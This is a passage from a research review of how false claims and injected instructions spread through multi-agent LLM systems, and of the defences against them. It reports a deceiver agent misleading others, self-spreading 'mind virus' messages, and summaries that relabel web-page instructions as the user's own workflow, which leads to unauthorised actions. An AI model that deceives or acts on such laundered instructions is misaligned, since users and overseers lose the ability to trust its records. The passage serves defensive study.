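The researchers wrote 120 stories in which an object moves from place to place. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents first exchanged messages and testimony, then discussed the question for three rounds. The experiment had an honest version, in which every agent told the truth, and another in which one of the two agents that had seen the object's final position gave a false account.

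GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 each ran all 120 stories in both the honest version and the version with a deceiver. At least three of the other four agents found the right location in 72.5% of honest runs and 14.2% of runs with a deceiver. About half of the failures with a deceiver ended with a majority for the false location, and the rest ended without agreement on any location.

Yan and colleagues then ran a test, using only GPT-5.5, in which the key agent left before the discussion. When it left without giving evidence, the others still reached a majority for the truth in 93 of 120 runs, so they didn't need its testimony. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they reached a majority for the truth in only 37. The results were close to those with a deceiver that stayed.

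More agents mentioned the false testimony as the rounds went on, but only if the deceiver stayed to promote it. Whether the deceiver stayed or left, 70% to 72% of the agents that mentioned the testimony adopted it. In the last round, after the deceiver had left, 273 honest agents still referred to it, and 197 of them accepted the location it gave.

More than 90% of the agents referred to the honest witness's testimony in every round, but that testimony often didn't contradict the false testimony. In one story, Lucas moves a turnip from a green bottle to a green pantry while Hannah watches. In the deceptive version, Hannah reports that the turnip later went back to the bottle. An agent that trusts both witnesses will conclude that the turnip is in the bottle, because Lucas's statement describes the earlier move.

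Lies that added a false later move did the most damage of the three kinds tested. To correct one, a witness would have to say that the turnip did not move again, because repeating that it went to the pantry does not contradict the lie. The official pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, since they contained true information that was compatible with the false claim.

The exit results show that a deceiver's influence persists after the deceiver is removed. They are weaker evidence that honest agents sustained the claim by repeating it, because the original testimony stayed on record and agents could reread it. Deleting the testimony after the first round would show whether repetition alone can sustain the claim. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the claim would eventually fade.

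Yan and colleagues also added three observers that had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a majority for the truth in 32 runs, about as often as the participants (31). But they reached a majority for the false location in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When observers took part in the discussion, the whole group reached 90% fewer majorities for the false location, but also fewer for the truth.

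The observers mostly replaced wrong answers with uncertainty. This helps if the group can wait or ask someone else, for example before making a payment, but it isn't a correction because the agents still don't know where the object is.

### A warning against messages that copy themselves

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a warning in advance worked much better. The paper studied ideas and instructions that spread by persuading each agent to pass them on. In one setting, agents exchanged messages in pairs and lost their working text between sessions, so an idea could last only if an agent saved it to a file.

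The researchers warned some agents about self-spreading patterns of thought by adding a paragraph to their standing instructions. These agents were almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new messages that could get past the warning. The warned agent often also persuaded the infected one to remove the message from its files.

These messages are easier to warn about than false claims. They typically contain a request for an agent to copy a text into its instructions and send it to others, and a warning can describe that request before anyone has seen the particular message. A false claim such as "The battery lasts forty days" contains no request and looks just like a true statement about a battery. The study didn't test factual claims, so its result doesn't conflict with the small effect of the reminder in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

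In the same study, agents that had saved the message in a file loaded automatically at the start of each session infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. A correction saved in a file that an agent rarely opens would probably have just as little effect.

### Deleting a claim after agents have copied it

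Suppose a research agent saves a page that says a battery lasts forty days. A second agent summarises the page as "suitable for month-long trips", and a third adds a rule to its travel checklist that hikers can leave the charger at home. Deleting the page leaves the summary and the rule in place, and a search for "forty days" won't find either of them.

Ding and colleagues describe deletion as a cascade for this reason. A deleted fact may survive in logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories, learned procedures and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that search tools use to compare texts by meaning. Correcting the original record has the same problem, because agents rarely revise what they derived from the old version.

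Some memory systems gradually lower the search ranking of unused records instead of deleting them, so the right question can still bring them up. Ding and colleagues also report tests in which supposedly forgotten information returned when someone asked for it under another name or through a chain of related questions.

When someone deletes or invalidates a record, one method they describe withdraws everything derived from it, then restores only what passes a new check. In the battery example, it would withdraw the summary and the checklist rule along with the page. But this works only if the system has recorded that both came from the page. An ordinary summary mixes several sources, often without recording which sentence came from which, so the links may be gone by the time someone discovers the error.

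Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, 200 deal with writing records, 66 with forgetting them and only 27 with rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. Even completely deleting a bad record wouldn't undo what someone had already done because of it, such as leaving a charger at home before a hike.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that a stored early error can later look like confirmation. If a page is deleted but a summary of it survives, an agent may count the two as separate sources when the page comes back. Incomplete deletion can therefore make a returning claim look well supported.

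### What a death certificate for a claim would need

Demers and colleagues used death certificates to keep deleted database items from coming back, but a certificate for a false claim would have to match every rewording of it. If certificates removed a fraction m of false records as soon as agents wrote them, the reproduction number of 3.0 in the example would fall to 0.5 + 2.5(1 − m). The claim could still sustain itself if the certificates missed more than 20% of these records, because the number would stay above 1.

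The match would also have to distinguish texts that assert a claim from texts that reject it. A refutation of the forty-day battery life contains the figure, so a certificate that removed every similar text would delete the refutation too. A safer design would attach the certificate to matching search results instead of deleting them. The agent would then see the correction together with the claim, even if it had forgotten an earlier correction.

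The certificate must override later copies of the claim. But if it overrode all later records, it could block a statement that had since become true, for example if Xiaomi released a wristband called Rowan. Only new evidence should therefore override the certificate, and distinguishing new evidence from copies of old evidence requires a record of where each statement came from.

Certificates would also need to outlast every copy of the false records, including those in backups and in the notes of offline agents. Keeping dormant certificates in only a few stores would achieve this with little storage. A developer would still have to decide who may issue and cancel certificates, because a mistaken certificate would suppress a true claim for as long as a correct one suppresses a false claim.

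## Checking claims before they are stored and tracing where they came from

The corrections in the previous section work only after someone notices a false claim. An admission check tests every claim before an agent stores it or passes it on.

### How strict a check must be

Suppose a check lets through a fraction a of false claims. Each adopter then causes only a times as many exposures, so the reproduction number falls from R to aR, and a rare claim dies out if

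a < 1/R

A claim with R = 3 dies out if the check stops more than two thirds of its copies. In the earlier example, messages contributed 0.5 to R and the shared store contributed 2.5. Checking only the store changes R to 0.5 + 2.5a, where a is the fraction of false records that pass the check. Because messages bypass the check, it has to stop more than 80% of false records to bring R below 1.

The formula uses the same a for every claim. But a check that passes 30% of false claims on average might always pass the same 30% and always stop the rest. The claims it passes still have R = 3, even though the average R across all false claims is below the threshold.

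If the check instead decides at random each time, someone planting a claim can keep trying. If each article has a 30% chance of passing, at least one of eleven will pass 98% of the time. One may be enough, since Qwen3-8B accepted most invented claims when only one of ten search results supported them.

A check also rejects some true claims. In a store that agents write back to, this loses information and also leaves fewer true records to dilute the false ones. Suppose a check passes a fraction a of false claims and a fraction b of true ones. While false records are rare, the probability that an admitted record is false is about kf × C(1) × a/b, where C is the copy function. The check therefore multiplies the store's reproduction number, kC(1), by a/b. A check that rejects 70% of true and false claims alike slows the store's growth but has no effect on its false share.

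### Three reports or one report three times

Many checks count how many sources agree, which works only if the sources are independent. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each source asserts the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three independent reports multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, giving odds of 64 to 9, or a probability of 0.88.

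If the second and third sources copied the first, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. Only the first report is then evidence, so the odds are 4 to 9 and the probability is 0.31. If the first report came from a fabricator, who would make the claim whether or not it was true, that report isn't evidence either, and the probability stays at 0.10.

An agent often can't tell whether reports are independent. Suppose it thinks three reports are equally likely to be copies or independent. They would all assert a true claim with probability (0.8 + 0.8³)/2, or 0.656, and a false one with probability (0.2 + 0.2³)/2, or 0.104. Their agreement therefore raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 6.3, which gives a probability of 0.41. This is much closer to the figure for copies than to the one for independent reports, because if the claim is false, the reports are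 far more likely to agree through copying than through three independent mistakes.

### Checking a note against its source

An agent can misread a page and save a fact that the page does not contain. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests a check for such errors. Before an agent saves a fact, a language model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports it. The check admits the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

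The researchers tested this on short synthetic texts and on two sets of real conversations, LoCoMo and MSC. For the conversations, they made each false fact by changing one detail in a true one, such as the country someone had moved from. Half of the candidate facts were false in every test. The table gives the results for the model Qwen2.5-32B. The share of false facts admitted can be calculated from the other two columns.

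| Test | False share of admitted facts | True facts admitted | False facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| MSC conversations | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |

In both conversation tests, the check lowered the share of facts that were false from 50% to about 35%. It stopped far more false facts on LoCoMo than on MSC, but it also stopped 42% of the true facts on LoCoMo. If these rates applied to a spreading claim, the check could contain one with R up to 3.3 at the LoCoMo rate but only up to 1.9 at the MSC rate. The samples are small, with 50 pairs of facts from LoCoMo and 41 from MSC.

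Using a better model, Llama 3.3 70B, reduced the false share to 19.0% on LoCoMo and 32.1% on MSC. On the synthetic texts, collecting ten ratings instead of one improved precision by at most two percentage points, presumably because a model that misjudges a passage once tends to misjudge it again.

Zhang and Li had also put the true facts into the agent's memory before the conversation tests, and the check searched that memory for evidence. It could therefore compare each false version with the true one, which would be impossible for a claim about a new product. Even so, the check rejected a surprising number of true facts on LoCoMo. Zhang and Li attribute this to the conversations often only implying those facts.

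The larger limitation, which Zhang and Li acknowledge, is that the check tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. An article about the Apollo-9 wristband fully supports the note "The Apollo-9 has quantum entanglement sensing", so an agent that copies the claim faithfully will pass. The check can stop an agent from introducing a false claim by misreading a source, but it does much less about false claims already in the sources.

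### A majority check protects the majority

Another kind of check compares a new claim with those already in the store. Chen and colleagues added one to their write-back loop, letting the agent save an answer only if it agreed with most of the eight records the agent had retrieved.

The check helped all five models when one record in ten was false at the start, and harmed all five when nine in ten were. In a retest of three models on seven new topics, stores that started mostly false ended up 73%, 75% and 93% false on average without the check, and about 99.4% false with it for all three models.

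If a store has nine false records and one true one, any eight of them include at least seven false ones. The check then rejects every true answer, however good the model is at spotting errors, and the store never gains a second true record. If the store has nine true records and one false one, the check rejects every false answer for the same reason.

A majority check therefore makes the initial majority permanent. It may suit topics for which a developer has already loaded verified records. But for a product with no other coverage, the first few articles are the majority, and if they are false, the check would reject accurate claims that contradict them.

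### What gets into a shared store

Li and colleagues compared several checks in their benchmark of six agents that share a store. The agents ran on one of four models, with 100 scenarios per model. The researchers tested these four checks, among others:

- A vote that admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and none contradicts it.
- A language model that judges whether to admit the claim.
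- A rule that requires two sources, after merging sources with nearly the same wording.
- A rule that admits a claim only if a recent source of an authoritative type, such as an official register, supports it and nothing contradicts it.

The table shows the percentage of false claims that each check admitted, followed by the percentage of true ones.

| Check | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 5 |
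|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
| Language-model judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 33 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Two sources | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Authoritative source | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

The first three checks never admitted a larger share of true claims than of false ones. The rule requiring two sources admitted false claims at more than twice the rate of true ones, which by the a/b calculation would have raised a store's reproduction number. Only the authority rule admitted a larger share of true claims, and it did not do so with Llama.

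These percentages overstate how much information is lost when true claims are rejected, because many claims repeat something already in the store. They also overstate the benefit of rejecting false claims. With Llama, the vote stopped 89% of false claims, most of which were restatements without a citation. But the number of times an agent answered a question while a false record was available fell by only 2%, because one admitted copy was enough to expose every reader.

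Li and colleagues also ran parts of two published memory systems. Mem0, which merges duplicates as agents write, merged 86% of the records that Llama agents wrote, but the store still contained a false claim in 60% of scenarios, compared with 63% without Mem0. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with similar records. It rejected 18% of false claims with Llama and at most 1% with the other three models. With Claude, it withheld none of the false claims, because each came with a source that supported it, but it withheld about a third of the true ones.

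### Copies that count as second sources

In a further test, one agent received two sources for a false claim, and the second source copied the first. The copy was word for word, reworded, or reworded and labelled as an official register entry. The table shows how often (in percent) another agent, which could see only the store, then asserted the false claim.

| Check | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
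|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Language-model judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Two sources | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Authoritative source | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Two sources, merged by meaning | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Two sources, with copying known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule requiring two sources stopped exact copies but not reworded ones. This is a serious weakness among language models, which reword almost everything they pass on. The authority rule stopped both kinds of copy when they were labeled as ordinary web text, but failed when someone labeled the copy official. Its protection therefore depends on how reliably labels are assigned.

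Each figure in the last two rows comes from 20 runs, compared with 40 for the other rows. In the first of these two rows, the check merged two sources if a language-inference program judged that each implied the other. This stopped most reworded copies and seems the most practical of the methods tested. The last row shows what a complete record of copying could achieve. Its check used the researchers' own record of which source had copied which, and no ordinary check would have that record.

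### How a summary loses its source

Agents often drop the source of a claim when they summarise what they have read. An agent may read on a seller's website that a battery lasts forty days and save only "battery life: forty days". The next agent to read this note can't tell whether the figure came from the seller, a laboratory or the user.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a worse case, in which the summary attributes a claim to a more trusted source than the real one. In the paper's example, a web page tells an agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent then records this in memory as the user's own workflow. Nothing in the note looks like an attack, and a later agent may act on it because the user appears to have requested it.

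In tests based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, 96% to 100% of the summaries written by each model presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. The effect on agents' behaviour varied much more. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the summaries, 99% misrepresented their source, but agents carried out the unauthorised action in only 8% of cases. A developer who checked only the agents' actions would have missed most of the false attributions in memory.

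These tests concern hidden requests rather than false claims about the world. But the notes contain a false claim about who wanted the workflow, and an agent could misreport the source of a battery figure in the same way.

### A rule that authority may not grow

Xu and colleagues propose a memory firewall based on the rule that summarising may keep information but may not give it more authority. The platform, not the model, labels each memory with its source and an authority level. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. A claim that draws on several sources gets the level of the least trusted one. Only a recorded event, such as the user confirming that particular action, can raise the level.

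Before an agent uses a tool, the firewall finds the memories that support the action and compares their level with the action's risk. External content is enough to justify reading a file. Opening a page requires user history, and spending money, sending an email or changing a password requires the user's confirmation.

With accurate source records, the firewall let through no unauthorised high-risk actions in any test. This was nearly certain in advance, because the firewall refuses high-risk actions without confirmation and the tests counted an action as unauthorised only if the user had not approved it. The firewall still allowed confirmed actions, in most tests all of them, which is the more informative result. When the researchers added 20 irrelevant memories to each task, it allowed 79% of confirmed actions if the agent retrieved ten memories and 99% if it retrieved twenty, because the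 agent first had to find the confirmation.

The firewall depends on complete and accurate records. With 20% of the source information missing, it still blocked every attack but allowed only 81% of confirmed actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 9% of attacks succeeded.

The firewall would limit the consequences of false claims more than their spread. External content has enough authority for an agent to read and repeat it, so the agent could still tell others that the battery lasts forty days, though it couldn't buy the wristband on that basis alone. Corroboration also doesn't raise a claim's authority, so a claim found on three independent websites stays at the external level.

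### Do agents use source labels?

Writing the source next to each record and letting the agent judge whether to trust it would be simpler, but the results so far are discouraging. When Xu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B to mention sources in its notes, without the firewall, 97% of attacks in the synthetic tests succeeded, compared with 87% for ordinary notes.

Chen and colleagues added source marks to their loop and predicted that the marks would make a mostly false store less likely to stay mostly false. This happened with only two of the five models. The agent's rate of copying false figures fell from 80% to 22% with one model but rose from 31% to 58% with another.

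In that loop, a mark showing that the agent wrote a record is little help in judging whether the record is true, because the agent's answers are only as good as what it retrieved. The researchers therefore also tested marks that matched the truth, misleading marks and marks assigned at random. Marks helped only when they matched the truth, and in all five models the outcome was best with truthful marks and worst with misleading ones.

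Random marks were harmful, averaging 0.86 on the researchers' outcome measure (higher is worse), while the midpoint between truthful and misleading marks was 0.66. Agents apparently assume that any label they see means something. These results rest on three topics per model, so the exact figures could easily change, but they are a reason for developers to test labels before adding them.

### A defence that tracks every claim

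Xie and colleagues built a defence program that checks claims and records their origin. It intercepts messages between agents without changing who can write to whom. The program keeps a lineage graph, in which each node is a claim with its source and time, and links show which claims support or contradict one another.

Suppose a research agent writes that a wristband weighs 30 grams and that its battery lasts forty days. The program handles the message as follows:

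1. It splits the message into separate claims, here one about weight and one about the battery.
2. It compares each with the claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them is green and may pass. A claim that contradicts them is red, as the battery figure would be if the program had confirmed a battery life of four days. If it has confirmed nothing about the battery, the claim is yellow.
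3. It applies one of three policies to yellow claims. The fast policy passes them on with a tag saying that they are uncertain. The balanced policy verifies those that come from hubs, such as agents that summarise or make decisions, and the strict policy verifies all of them. To verify a claim, the program searches a knowledge base and asks a language model to judge the evidence. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow.
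4. If any claim is red, the program blocks the whole message and returns it to its author with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and sends the rest.
5. It adds the claims to the lineage graph. Yellow claims enter as unverified, and the program does not use them to confirm others.

The last step addresses false corroboration by keeping an unverified claim unconfirmed, no matter how many times an agent repeats it in different words.

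The researchers tested the program with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph on false claims that were stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table compares the program with three other defences: self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it; AGrail, which checks whole messages; and the control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent may hand work to another.

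| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable clean output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

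AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the false claim out of most outputs, but usually by stopping the team from finishing its work. The lineage program could remove a single claim and let the rest of the message through, so nearly all its clean outputs were also usable.

The strict policy uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast one to raise the share of clean outputs from 89% to 94%. The fast policy is therefore efficient on average, but it did much worse than the other two when an attacker disguised the claim as company policy in LangGraph. It kept the claim out of only 58% of outputs, compared with about 85% for the others. When the claim was disguised as a security fix, all three policies kept it out of 77% of outputs, so the extra verification didn't help.

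The averages also include plainly stated claims, which seldom reached the final output even without a defence. Excluding them lowers the three figures only slightly, to 86%, 90% and 93%.

### Detection without blocking

To find out which parts of the program mattered, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time under the strict policy.

| Version | Final output free of the false claim | Tokens per run |
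|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking and rewriting | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

The version without blocking still screened and verified every claim, but it achieved almost nothing because the false claims went on to the next agent anyway. It used nearly five times as many tokens as having no defence. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the notes that named their sources failed in much the same way, and only the firewall stopped agents from acting on them.

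The fast policy only tags uncertain claims before forwarding them. If warnings do so little, most of the policy's success probably came from claims the program could block without further verification because they contradicted something it had already confirmed.

The program therefore works best when it has a reliable reference. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for their tests. If a knowledge base contained nothing about the Apollo-9, the claim about its sensor would stay yellow under every policy and reach the next agent with a tag. If the knowledge base included the promotional articles, the program might confirm the claim and then block agents that denied it, much as a majority check does.

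### What a record of origin can establish

A record of origin can show where a claim entered a system and which later claims may have come from it. If it shows that three reports are really one, the 0.88 in the earlier calculation becomes 0.31. But a log of what each agent read leaves some doubt about which claims came from which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influenced it. A false memory can cause an agent to act without justifying the action, and a page can be in an agent's input without affecting its answer.

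The store in the benchmark by Li and colleagues logged every record that an agent retrieved, but its log could not show which record the agent had restated. The researchers relied on the agents to declare this themselves. In 60 runs, Claude agents declared that they had drawn on a shared record for 189 claims, while Qwen agents never made such a declaration.

A cautious developer could treat everything an agent read before writing as a possible source. This would avoid mistaking a copy for an independent report, as long as the log of what the agent read was complete. But agents that read the same store could then hardly ever confirm one another's findings. To get independent confirmation, the developer would have to keep some agents away from the store until they had reported.

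The log itself can be wrong or forged. Wang and colleagues found few systems that report any protection against someone altering their records afterwards.

Even perfect knowledge of who copied whom does not show whether a claim is true. When Li and colleagues gave their check this knowledge, it rejected copied claims whether they were true or false. Among claims with two independent sources, it admitted 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. The 0.88 in the earlier calculation also depends on sources being right 80% of the time, and that figure has to come from their past accuracy or from outside evidence. Sources can all be wrong, each for its own reasons, and a record of origin will still correctly show that they are independent.

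Records kept inside a system also don't show where information came from before it entered the system. If an agent logged everything it read about the Apollo-9, its log would list separate web pages but not show their common origin. Someone would have to learn that from the accounts that posted the pages or from the person responsible.
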